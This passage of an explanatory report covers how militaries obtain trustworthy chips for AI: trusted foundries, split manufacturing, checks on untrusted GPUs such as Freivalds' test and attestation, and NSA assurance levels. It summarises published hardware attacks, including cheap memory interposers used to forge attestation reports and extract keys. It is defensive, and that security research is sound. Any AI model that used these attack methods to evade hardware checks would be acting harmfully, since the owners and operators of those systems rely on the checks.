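The government-owned MESA plant still depends on outside companies. A subsidiary of Honeywell, an American company, manages Sandia under contract. Chip designers who use the plant work with a kit of files made for software from Cadence, a commercial vendor, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services*. If someone had altered that software to add a hidden circuit, the plant would make the circuit along with the rest of the chip.

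The manufacturing machines also come from outside suppliers. In 2018 Sandia began converting the plant from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, largely because it wanted a more dependable supply of materials, tools and service. A small plant is unlikely to persuade equipment makers to support a wafer size that most of their customers have abandoned. Sandia Lab News' *MESA fabs get an upgrade* (2019) reports that Sandia had to modify or replace every machine that touched a wafer. Builders tore down a wall to remove one 19-year-old machine, and engineers then had to retune hundreds of interrelated settings to produce the same chips as before.

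An attacker could stop production through a manufacturing machine much more easily than they could add a working Trojan, which would be hard. Every chip factory needs dry vacuum pumps, and tampering with them could shut down a whole production line, according to *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The United States had no factory that made these pumps, so the government is helping to pay for one.

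Third-party design blocks are a smaller problem for Sandia than they would be for a government making its own AI accelerator. Sandia has a library of fairly simple blocks, such as converters between analogue and digital signals. An AI accelerator would also need memory controllers and very fast data links, and the government would probably have to buy at least some of them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Fabrication, Testing and Validation Capabilities* says Sandia works with other trusted foundries on complex chips and can prepare designs for processes as fine as 7 nm. Sandia is developing a successor to its 350 nm process, but for future nuclear weapons rather than for AI.

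### The Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon has found it hard to pay for its own chip plant. An earlier government plant closed after becoming increasingly expensive, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Chip factories have very high fixed costs, and armed forces buy too few custom chips to keep the cost per chip low.

The Pentagon therefore turned to a commercial factory operating under government security rules. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to obtain trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, and the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with IBM, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

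This gave the Pentagon access to advanced chips without building a factory, but made it dependent on IBM's business plans. For more than a decade, IBM was the Pentagon's only source of leading-edge custom chips. In July 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. GAO told Congress that year that continued access was "uncertain", and criticised the Pentagon for not looking for alternatives when its own advisers had first called the matter urgent.

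Other companies can join the programme by getting accreditation from the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency. It accredits companies separately for design, mask making, manufacturing, packaging, testing and brokering. Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* says a trusted source has to do four things:

- keep a record of who has held each chip at every step, known as a chain of custody
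- guard against interruptions in supply
- prevent anyone from tampering with the chips, on purpose or by accident
- protect the chips from people who want to copy them or look for weaknesses

To meet these conditions, a supplier needs security-cleared buildings and staff, controlled manufacturing processes, and internal and outside audits (Chesebrough, *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, 2024). The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) reviews each accreditation every year. The top category, 1A, corresponds to what the Pentagon called Mission Assurance Category 1, which covered systems so important to forces in the field that their failure would be unacceptable. This link appears in DMEA's *Accreditation of Trust* (2018), a certificate for the defence company BAE Systems.

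Accreditation means that the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) has judged a factory's people and procedures, not that it has examined any particular chip. Good factory records do make a suspicious chip easier to trace.

The Pentagon's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires an accredited supplier only for custom chips in national security systems and other critical military systems. If none is available, the head of the military department or agency concerned has to approve another source. The requirement does not apply to off-the-shelf GPUs because they are not custom chips. The policy still calls for assurance that matches the part's importance, but this does not have to come from an accredited factory.

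GlobalFoundries remains the programme's main manufacturer. In September 2023 it won a new ten-year contract, the third in the series that began with IBM. The contract is worth up to $3.1 billion, but the Pentagon may spend much less. The first payment was $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). Each military programme can choose how much security to pay for, from the company's ordinary commercial protections, through handling under export controls, to full Category 1A production.

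### How far accredited factories are from AI accelerators

In May 2023, DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, whose finest process is 12 nm. DMEA's director said this would give the Pentagon the most advanced custom-chip process available from any accredited supplier, according to GlobalFoundries' *Securely manufactured chips to be used in DoD systems* (2023). The process still appears to be the most advanced, and GlobalFoundries cannot easily offer a finer one because it stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018.

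Nvidia last used a 12 nm process for its leading data-centre GPU in 2017, when it made the V100, which had 21 billion transistors. Its Rubin GPU, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has 336 billion. The industry went through 10, 7 and 5 nm generations between the two. An accredited 12 nm factory could therefore make a modest AI chip, perhaps one used in a missile to recognise targets, but not a competitive chip for running large language models.

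Current accelerators come mainly from Taiwan, and even the GPUs that TSMC makes in Arizona are sent to Taiwan for packaging. The United States had only about a quarter of the world's advanced packaging in 2020, according to GAO. The accredited list includes some packaging plants, such as one in Florida run by the American chip maker SkyWater, which Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology* describes. But an accredited plant can't necessarily join large GPUs to their memory in the quantities Nvidia needs.

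### Dividing a chip between two factories

Split manufacturing is an attempt to use an advanced foundry without showing it the whole design. The advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which have the smallest features. It then sends the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory, which adds the upper layers of wiring. These are coarser, so an older factory can make them. Because the first foundry never receives the complete circuit, an employee there would find it harder to copy the chip or choose a good place for a Trojan.

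The foundry can still guess many of the missing connections, because design software normally puts connected parts close together to keep the wires short. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this pattern to correctly identify 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. They also proposed a defence that rearranges the design to mislead the attacker. Even with this defence, split manufacturing would not stop cruder sabotage, such as changing the dopants in some transistors so that chips fail early.

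Split manufacturing also faces large practical obstacles. The second factory has to line up its wiring with a pattern that another company printed, and if the finished chips don't work, each company can blame the other. Sandia's plant could not act as the second factory for a modern GPU, because advanced foundries use 12-inch wafers and Sandia's machines take 8-inch ones. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began funding work on split manufacturing in 2011, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to make AI accelerators this way.

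*U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that in 2017 the Pentagon was working on several technical methods to make any foundry safe enough for classified custom chips, and hoped to use several advanced factories by 2019. These methods evidently did not solve the problem, since Congress later paid for a secure production line instead.

### Intel's secure line and the new American plants

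Congress set aside $3.5 billion in 2024 for the Secure Enclave, a programme meant to give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a secure supply of leading-edge chips. The Commerce Department announced an award of up to $3 billion to Intel in September 2024. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for partly with Secure Enclave money, and Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the programme. GAO left the Secure Enclave out of both of its recent reviews of government chip funding, so outsiders have little information about its progress.

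Even if Secure Enclave succeeds, it would not automatically supply Nvidia's GPUs, because a design made for TSMC's process needs extensive rework before Intel can manufacture it. The Pentagon would have to persuade Nvidia to do that work for a small number of sales, or use a different accelerator.

The largest effort is the programme of subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which helps companies build chip factories in the United States. These figures come from the 2025 GAO review and from GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026):

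| Measure | GAO's figure |
|---|---|
| Projects with funding, July 2026 | 49, at 24 companies |
| Direct funding paid out, April 2026 | $13.1 billion, about 42% of the total awarded |
| US share of leading-edge processor and other logic chips | None in 2022; the Commerce Department estimates 20% by 2030 |
| Last planned completion date, as of July 2025 | October 2033 |
| Research awards cancelled | $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided |

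One leading-edge factory in Phoenix, apparently TSMC's, was officially complete by June 2025. The nine projects added since then will do little for AI chips, because seven produce materials such as metals and magnets and the other two concern power electronics. The Commerce Department has also cancelled or paused awards for research on advanced packaging, a step for which Arizona's GPUs still go to Taiwan. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements on packaging research, and the department accepted its recommendation to produce one.

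An American factory offers some protection against backdoors. A foreign government can't easily order the factory's staff to alter a chip, American investigators can visit, and finished chips travel a shorter distance. But the subsidies mainly address shortages. When choosing projects, officials looked at companies' foreign ties and cybersecurity, and some companies promised the Pentagon priority access to their technology. These conditions fall well short of Category 1A, which requires cleared staff and a chain of custody. Making chips in America also doesn't protect against a bad design block or a dishonest employee.

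### Accredited factories or evidence about each chip

Because of this gap, specialists disagree about what the Pentagon should demand. Some want accredited factories to remain the standard for important chips. Others would let the Pentagon use any capable factory if it collects enough evidence about the chips themselves. Around 2020, Pentagon research officials began calling the second approach "zero trust", a term from network security for not trusting anyone just because they are inside the network's perimeter.

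Cost is the most obvious argument for commercial factories. GAO says a new chip factory can cost several billion dollars and take two to five years to start operating. A $5 billion factory that lasted ten years would cost $500 million a year for construction alone. The GlobalFoundries contract averages at most $310 million a year. At that level of spending, the Pentagon can pay for special security at a factory that also has commercial customers, but it could not support an advanced factory by itself. Supporters of accreditation can reply that the programme already reduces costs by letting several military designs share a wafer.

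Commercial factories also offer more advanced technology. A working group on trusted microelectronics warned in 2017 that the lack of advanced accredited foundries could cause a "crisis" for the Pentagon, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*. AI has strengthened this argument. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that whoever controls AI technology and its supply chain will have a significant advantage in future wars. An army that accepted only accredited chips would avoid some backdoors but might face an enemy with much better AI.

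Accredited suppliers are the better source of old technology. A weapon can stay in service for decades, while a commercial chip maker may drop a product after a few years. Chesebrough argued in an earlier presentation that trusted suppliers keep parts available long after ordinary manufacturers would have stopped. In his 2024 slides, he adds that an electronic component has so many suppliers that securing commercial products is difficult "if not impossible". He was speaking for a programme that his firm is contracted to promote, alongside an alliance of accredited companies that would lose business if the Pentagon relaxed the rules. His point about old parts is still sound, but IBM's sale shows that an accredited supplier can disappear too.

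The two sides disagree about how to deal with the danger of insiders. Accredited factories screen their employees, limit who can handle a job and record what happens to each wafer, which would make an attack harder and riskier. But a security clearance cannot guarantee loyalty. Inspecting the finished chip could expose tampering by a disloyal employee whom another background check might not catch. Accreditation also offers little protection against an attacker outside the factory, such as someone at the company that wrote the design software.

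Evidence about a finished chip cannot replace accreditation when the design is secret. A laboratory cannot show whether someone at the foundry copied the layout, even if it may be able to show that the chip was not altered. The risk of copying is a strong reason to use cleared staff for a chip that encrypts military messages or guides a missile. It matters much less for an off-the-shelf GPU, which any foreign government can buy and study.

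Imaging can provide good evidence about chips of about 28 nm and larger, and accredited factories can also make them, so a buyer can have both protections. Accredited factories cannot supply 3 nm chips, as supporters of zero trust point out, but these supporters do not yet have strong evidence to offer in place of accreditation.

The Pentagon's policy *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) keeps the preference for accredited suppliers of custom chips. For the Pentagon's chip needs in general, it allows accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method that the head of the department or agency approves. It also counts the use of an accredited supplier as one form of evidence, along with test results, security features and checks for counterfeits.

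Military buyers will often have to use the risk-based route for a commercial GPU, because no accredited factory makes it and the available evidence is incomplete. The official who approves it can examine the delivery records, the firmware and the maker's test results, but has to rely largely on assurances from Nvidia and TSMC about the silicon.

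## How to compute on hardware that is not fully trusted

Buyers who cannot rule out a backdoor in a GPU can still limit the damage it could do. No single measure protects against leaked secrets, altered results and shutdown, so most buyers need several.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting outside connections | Leaks and remote commands | Altered results, and triggers such as a date |
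| Watching outgoing traffic | Large leaks | Small secrets hidden in normal traffic |
| Hiding the end use | Backdoors meant for one buyer | Backdoors in every copy |
| Comparing different makers' chips | Altered results | Leaks, and flaws in parts the chips share |
| Checking results mathematically | Altered results | Leaks and shutdown |
| Attestation | Unapproved firmware | Flaws put in by the maker |
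| Non-AI fallbacks | Shutdown | Leaks, and errors nobody notices |

### Isolation and traffic monitoring

The simplest protection against leaks is to give the machine no outside connection. A program like the one in the Zbtlink routers, which took its commands from an outside server, could then receive no commands. But a payload triggered by a date, or by data the owner loads, could still alter results or stop the machine. The owner also has to bring in updates and take out results, and an attacker could use either route. A hidden radio would bypass the isolation unless the room blocks radio signals.

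Many military systems need network connections because their users are far away. Their owners can allow traffic only to a few listed addresses and record everything that leaves. The monitoring equipment should come from a different supplier than the server, since a compromised network card could hide its own traffic from software on the same machine.

Monitoring works much better for large secrets than for small ones. Suppose a compromised server answers 10,000 questions a day and hides one byte in each answer, perhaps through its choice of words. An outsider who could read the answers could recover a 32-byte encryption key from 32 of them. Copying a model with 400 billion one-byte weights this way would take about 110,000 years. A cap on outgoing data therefore protects the model fairly well, but the keys belong in a separate device that the GPU cannot read.

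### Hiding the end use

A buyer can also make itself harder to target. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-05* reproduces a US government security control that lists "obscuring the end use" and "blind or filtered buys" among the useful methods. In a blind buy, the seller does not learn who the real customer is. The NSA could intercept routers because it knew where each box was going. If an attacker had altered one server in a warehouse of 1,000, a buyer who picked ten at random would have a 1% chance of getting it.

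Buying anonymously does not protect against a backdoor in every copy, and it is hard to do with AI hardware because few customers order thousands of GPUs. The vendor may also recognise a military customer later from its update downloads or support calls. Anonymous purchases from ordinary dealers give up the chain of custody that accredited suppliers provide, which brings back the risk of counterfeits.

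### Comparing chips from different makers

Two chips from different makers can run the same work and compare results. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a third chip makes it possible to choose the correct one by majority vote. The SAFER PATH system does this with off-the-shelf processors, according to *HOACS* (2024). Voting assumes that the same Trojan is unlikely to be in every version, as *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) explains. For a wrong answer to win the vote, two unrelated backdoors would have to produce it from the same input, which is very improbable.

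This assumption is weaker than it looks for AI accelerators, because TSMC makes the leading GPUs of both Nvidia and AMD, and a handful of companies supply the memory. Buying both brands protects better against a dishonest designer than against a dishonest foundry.

Running everything twice also roughly doubles the cost. A cheaper option is to rerun a random 5% of the work on the second machine. If a payload altered 60 answers, this check would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But it would miss a single altered answer 95% of the time, so sampling is a poor defence when one error could be decisive.

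Comparing the outputs of several chips makes leaks more likely, if anything, because more chips handle the secret. Designers of encryption devices can divide the work so that no single chip has to be trustworthy. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) presents such a device, which stays secure even when several of its components contain Trojans.

When the comparison fails or the machine stops, people need another way to do the job. A ship's crew can go back to conventional navigation, and analysts can read the photographs themselves. The fallback must not share the suspect chips or their power controllers, and its users have to practise with it. It helps only once someone has noticed the problem, and problems with AI are often hard to notice.

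### Freivalds' check

A small trusted processor can check much of a GPU's work without repeating it, using a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The method checks products of matrices, the tables of numbers that AI accelerators multiply. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) puts such multiplication at over 90% of the computing in the most advanced AI work.

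Suppose a GPU receives matrices A and B and returns C, supposedly their product. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The check multiplies B by r first and then A by the result, so it never multiplies A by B. If C is correct, the two sides always match. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns 51 instead of 50.

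| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses any other wrong product at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in column k. Suppose every random number except the k-th is fixed. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes an entry of Dr, so that entry is nonzero for at least one of the two choices, which exposes the error.

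If the checker repeats the test with fresh random numbers, the chance that a wrong product passes k rounds is at most

2⁻ᵏ

Twenty rounds of checking bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below one in a million. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and one round takes about 50 million, so twenty rounds take about 1.5% as many as the full product.

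In practice the check can take longer, because GPUs are inefficient at small operations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured ten rounds on several types of chip. Run one after another, they took 3 to 12% as long as the multiplication even for matrices of 16,384 or larger, compared with about 0.2% expected from the arithmetic alone. Running all ten together was six to seven times as fast on an Nvidia H100.

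The GPU must return its answer before the checker chooses r, because an attacker who knew r could choose a wrong product whose errors cancel out in the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) builds this rule into its design. The check also has to run outside the suspect GPU and start from a clean copy of the weights. It would then catch the kind of attack Eclypsium demonstrated, since altered weights in the GPU would give different products from the clean weights. An accredited factory might be able to make the processor that runs this check even if it cannot make a competitive GPU.

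### Rounding and the steps in between

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied the check to image-recognition networks. An untrusted GPU computed the matrix products, while a protected area of an Intel processor checked them and did the remaining steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Those steps made up about 1.5% of the computing in one network. Slalom ran 6 to 20 times as fast as the protected area alone. An unchecked GPU ran at least 50 times as fast as the protected area, so Slalom had less than half the speed of an unchecked GPU.

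Freivalds' check needs exact equality, but GPUs round their results. Tramèr and Boneh therefore multiplied the weights and inputs by 256 and rounded them to whole numbers, so that the arithmetic would be exact. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5%.

The alternative is to accept small differences. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance separately for each device. In one test, a corrupted product was off by 0.00201, more than three times the tolerance of 0.000606. An attacker could still make changes smaller than the tolerance, which can sometimes alter a language model's answer. Someone also has to set the tolerance, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases it on runs of an honest GPU, which a suspicious buyer may not have.

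Language models are harder to check than Slalom's networks. They repeatedly compare each word with all the earlier ones, which requires huge numbers of exponentials, and Freivalds' check does not cover these. Chen and colleagues let the GPU calculate the exponentials and check them using the fact that eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. The checker raises the GPU's answers to secret powers, multiplies the results and takes a single logarithm. This should equal the sum of the original numbers, each multiplied by its secret power. With prompts of 6,000 tokens (pieces of words), this method was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the Slalom approach. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights.

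Freivalds' check saves no work when a model writes one token at a time for a single user, because the model then multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers, and the check takes as much work as the multiplication. Slalom addresses this by preparing part of the check in advance and reusing the secret random numbers. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reuse gradually leaks the secret. It instead uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake over many numbers, so that testing a few at random is likely to reveal it. With this method, a laptop without a separate GPU checked Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, at 7 to 15 tokens per second.

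A server can also produce a cryptographic proof that its answer is correct. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, Anthropic's system for such proofs, needs 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of the same model. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system that proves the whole reply, including where it stops, reports that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Maverick's approach looks much more practical for an army that owns both the server and the checking computer.

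These checks examine only the numbers that the GPU returns, so a GPU that returned the correct product and also sent the model's weights to an enemy would pass them all. Slalom has a second mode that hides the input from the GPU. The trusted processor adds random numbers to the input before passing it on, then subtracts their effect from the result. But the GPU still sees the model's weights. Such masking is also easy to get wrong, and Merbaum and colleagues found that a later variant of Slalom can leak information about the input.

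### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed report by a device about its own identity and the software it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on Nvidia's H100:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks the signatures on its firmware. It then derives a second key from the secret key and the firmware's cryptographic fingerprints.
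3. The owner's verification program collects the GPU's certificates, traces them back to Nvidia's own and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has withdrawn any of them.
4. If the certificates pass, the program asks for a report. The GPU lists fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs the list with the second key.
5. The program checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved values that Nvidia publishes.

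The request for a report normally includes a fresh random number, so nobody can answer it with an old report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists checking this number as one of the three basic checks, along with checking the signature and the fingerprints. An isolated data centre has no connection to Nvidia's services, so its staff would have to bring in copies of the approved values and the list of withdrawn certificates.

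Attestation is good at detecting firmware that someone replaced during shipping, but it cannot rule out a flaw the maker put in. A Trojan in the transistors would not change the firmware's fingerprints, and official firmware with a backdoor would match the maker's approved values. The circuit that produces the attestation report is also part of the suspect chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the protocol stops a maker from working with a spy agency to issue valid reports for a compromised system.

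The attestation report also leaves out some parts of an AI server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer using Nvidia's B300 servers cannot yet use attestation to verify the software that manages the switches between GPUs, or the routes those switches use. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100 in its protected mode and found 1,042 control fields that the host computer could still read. They couldn't tell what most of these fields do because Nvidia does not publish the details.

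### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a server's main memory and is meant to prevent even the server's administrators from reading it. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the protection also covers the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Customers rely on attestation to check that the protection is on.

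In 2025, two groups showed that a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory can defeat this protection. KU Leuven reported that its researchers extracted sensitive information with a module costing less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, spent under $1,000 on a similar setup, for which earlier work had cited a cost of about $170,000. They obtained the secret attestation key of a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports. They also ran GPU work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

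Earlier devices for attacking DDR5, a newer type of server memory, needed bulky equipment. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a $159 device that someone can install in minutes and then control through software. It makes the server's memory ignore selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The researchers used it to make a virtual machine containing a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

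These weaknesses come from the design of the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in the 2025 attacks, identical data at the same address always looked identical when encrypted, so an observer could tell when a value repeated. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot fix this in current processors. Intel (2025) says its technology does not promise to stop such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

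A guarded military data centre is much less exposed than a rented server because an attacker has to physically reach the machine. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as one possible route, so when a server arrives, staff should check the memory slots for an extra circuit board, which is far easier to find than a few extra transistors.

Guards do not stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root attestation secret of an AMD server processor using only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) used software to forge reports for AMD's protected virtual machines. Even an accurate report does not show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which an attacker diverted a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one.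 Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places. An army could do this by recording the identity of every processor it installs.

### Data centres, drones and missiles

A data centre has the space, power and staff for most of these measures. For classified work, it is probably best to start with isolation, a physical inspection on arrival and attestation of every GPU, which all cost little compared with the hardware. A separate processor could then check the matrix products, and a second make of accelerator could rerun a sample of the answers. How much of this is worth paying for depends on the consequences of failure, which the NSA's levels of assurance rank.

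A drone cannot be isolated in the same way, because it has to observe its surroundings, and an enemy could use a painted pattern or a radio signal there as the trigger. The drone also has little weight or battery power to spare for a second computer. It could instead run two different versions of the same program on one processor and compare their results, with a third version to settle disagreements. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) proposes this for off-the-shelf chips. This method could expose a Trojan that corrupts one version, but not a Trojan that stops the processor.

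Freivalds' check may suit a drone's camera better than a chatbot. Tramèr and Boneh found that it saves work even on a single image in the most common type of image-recognition step. A simple chip from an accredited factory could run the check, and could also run a basic autopilot if the check failed. Attestation is useful before launch, but an enemy who captures a drone has unlimited time to attack it physically, so the owner should stop accepting attestation reports from any drone that goes missing.

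A missile may have only seconds to respond to a failed check and no operator to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should abort or continue on simpler guidance. If it aborts, an enemy could stop the attack with a backdoor that merely causes errors. Continuing avoids this, but is acceptable only if the simpler guidance is accurate enough to avoid hitting the wrong target. If it is not, the designers have to accept the risk that an enemy could trigger an abort or keep the suspect chip out of the missile.

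## How the NSA's levels of assurance match protection to consequences

The designers of a missile, a drone or a data centre can use the NSA's levels of assurance to decide how much protection each custom chip needs. The three levels, LoA1 to LoA3, rise with the harm a failure could do, and each includes the protections of those below it. Johnson (2023), in *Field Programmable Gate Array Levels of Assurance and Best Practices Overview*, describes the resulting confidence in a chip as acceptable at LoA1, medium at LoA2 and high at LoA3. Johnson directs the technical work on FPGAs at the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of Pentagon organisations, including the NSA, whose laboratories help military programmes check their hardware and software.

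A programme, the office that develops or buys a military system, first rates the whole system and then each custom chip in it. After that, it applies the protections in the NSA's guide for each chip's type and level of assurance.

### Rating the system

The programme has to consider what would happen if the system failed, and also what an enemy could do by subverting it, which means secretly making it work against its owner. The NSA's 2022 report gives these criteria:

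| Level | If the system fails | If an enemy subverts it | Effect on essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | The government loses a meaningful amount of capability | Harm to American people, property or interests | They remain available |
| LoA2 | Grave consequences | Serious harm | They may get worse, but backups can take over, and the failure does not spread across many systems |
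| LoA3 | Extremely grave consequences | Exceptionally grave harm | They stop, and the failure may spread across many systems and threaten the government's existence |

The senior official who approves each stage of the programme makes the final decision. That official needs some discretion because the criteria, which the NSA calls "typical", leave a gap between LoA2 and LoA3. A system with no backup does not fit LoA2, but it does not fit LoA3 either if its loss would fall well short of threatening the government's existence. The cautious choice in such a case would be LoA3.

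Systems not important enough for LoA1 fall outside the scheme, although the NSA suggests that their programmes consider some LoA1 protections anyway. The Navy's teaching supercomputer in Monterey probably belongs in this group. Programmes that need radiation-hardened chips should almost always use LoA2 or LoA3, according to the NSA's LoA1 guide for FPGAs. The rating is separate from a system's secrecy level, because losing a system that contains no secrets can still be dangerous.

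The criteria cover failure more thoroughly than subversion. A backup helps when the main system stops, but not when it keeps giving plausible wrong answers. Even an AI system with a good backup may therefore not belong at LoA1 if a hidden error could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Rating each chip

At first, every critical component gets the same level as the system. The programme then works out how much of the mission would fail if that component failed, using a four-step scale that the Pentagon also uses for other security planning. This table, from Johnson's slides, combines the two ratings:

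| System's level | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Significant, unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | Not applicable | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

A chip's level of assurance can therefore be lower than its system's, but not higher. Even a part whose failure would completely disable an LoA1 system is still LoA1.

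A programme can give a chip with a minor job a lower level only if it shows that an enemy who controlled the chip could not use it to reach or influence something more important. For networked components, the NSA therefore requires that no component have a lower level than another with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection.

A trusted relationship exists when one device supplies input that another can act on. For example, a thermometer has a trusted relationship with a controller that shuts down an engine when the reading gets too high. The NSA also regards two devices on the same network or bus (a set of shared wires) as a risk to each other, even if they never communicate in normal use.

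### The aircraft example

The NSA illustrates the scheme with an imaginary aircraft at LoA3. The programme starts by assigning LoA3 to every critical component, then analyses each one and lowers the level of some. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the ground speed sensor ends up at LoA1, the flight controls at LoA2 and the encrypted communications at LoA3.

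The LoA2 rating for the flight controls is odd. In an LoA3 system, a component gets LoA2 only if its failure would cause a partial, acceptable loss, but an aircraft that cannot steer will crash. The rating makes sense if the aircraft has a second, independent way to steer. Similarly, the ground speed sensor's rating implies that losing the sensor has a negligible effect, perhaps because satellite navigation also shows the crew how fast they are going.

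The connection rule could raise these ratings. If the flight controls act directly on the sensor's readings, the two have a trusted relationship and the sensor must meet LoA2. If the encrypted radio shares an unfiltered bus with the flight controls and the sensor, all three must meet LoA3. The lower ratings are therefore possible only if the aircraft's designers have separated these parts.

The example also shows that few systems should start at LoA3. Losing one cargo plane would not threaten the government's existence. A nuclear bomber, or an aircraft from which a president could command a war, would fit the criteria better.

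### Which attacks count at each level

The level also determines which attacks a programme has to guard against. At LoA1, these are only the cheap, effective attacks an enemy is most likely to try. At LoA3, the programme also has to consider attacks that are extremely expensive or that the enemy can barely control.

The NSA assesses how much access, technology and investment an attack takes. It also assesses how useful the attack would be to the attacker, based on its effect and how well the attacker could control its target and timing.

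| | LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point of entry | One difficult point, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public tools and research | Methods not yet public but likely to work | Methods that someone could feasibly develop |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years of expert work | Up to about 50 person-years | A national programme |
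| Effect | Disables the system or takes it over | Creates a weakness for later use | Makes the system generally worse |
| Control | Attacker chooses the target and the moment | Attack works on some systems, but the attacker cannot choose which | Attacker has little control |

A person-year is one person's work for a year, so six person-years could be three people working for two years. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, an attack at the LoA1 limit costs $1.8 million in labour and one at the LoA2 limit costs $15 million. That is about the estimated price of the single rack in Monterey, and well within the budget of a large intelligence agency.

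The NSA is strict about what counts as difficult access. It counts any network with an internet connection as an easy point of entry, whatever its other defences. Each American employee without a security clearance and each foreign-owned company in the supply chain is also an easy point. Citizens of a high-threat country who work in the supply chain together count as one easy point, however many there are, presumably because their government could give them all orders. A difficult point might be a network with no outside connection, or one American with a clearance.

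An attack belongs at LoA1 only if it meets all five LoA1 conditions. The NSA sorts the rest by combining overall cost with overall usefulness:

| Usefulness to the attacker | Low cost | Moderate cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 |
| Moderate | LoA2 | LoA2 | LoA3 |
| Low | LoA3 | LoA3 | LoA3, if relevant to the system |

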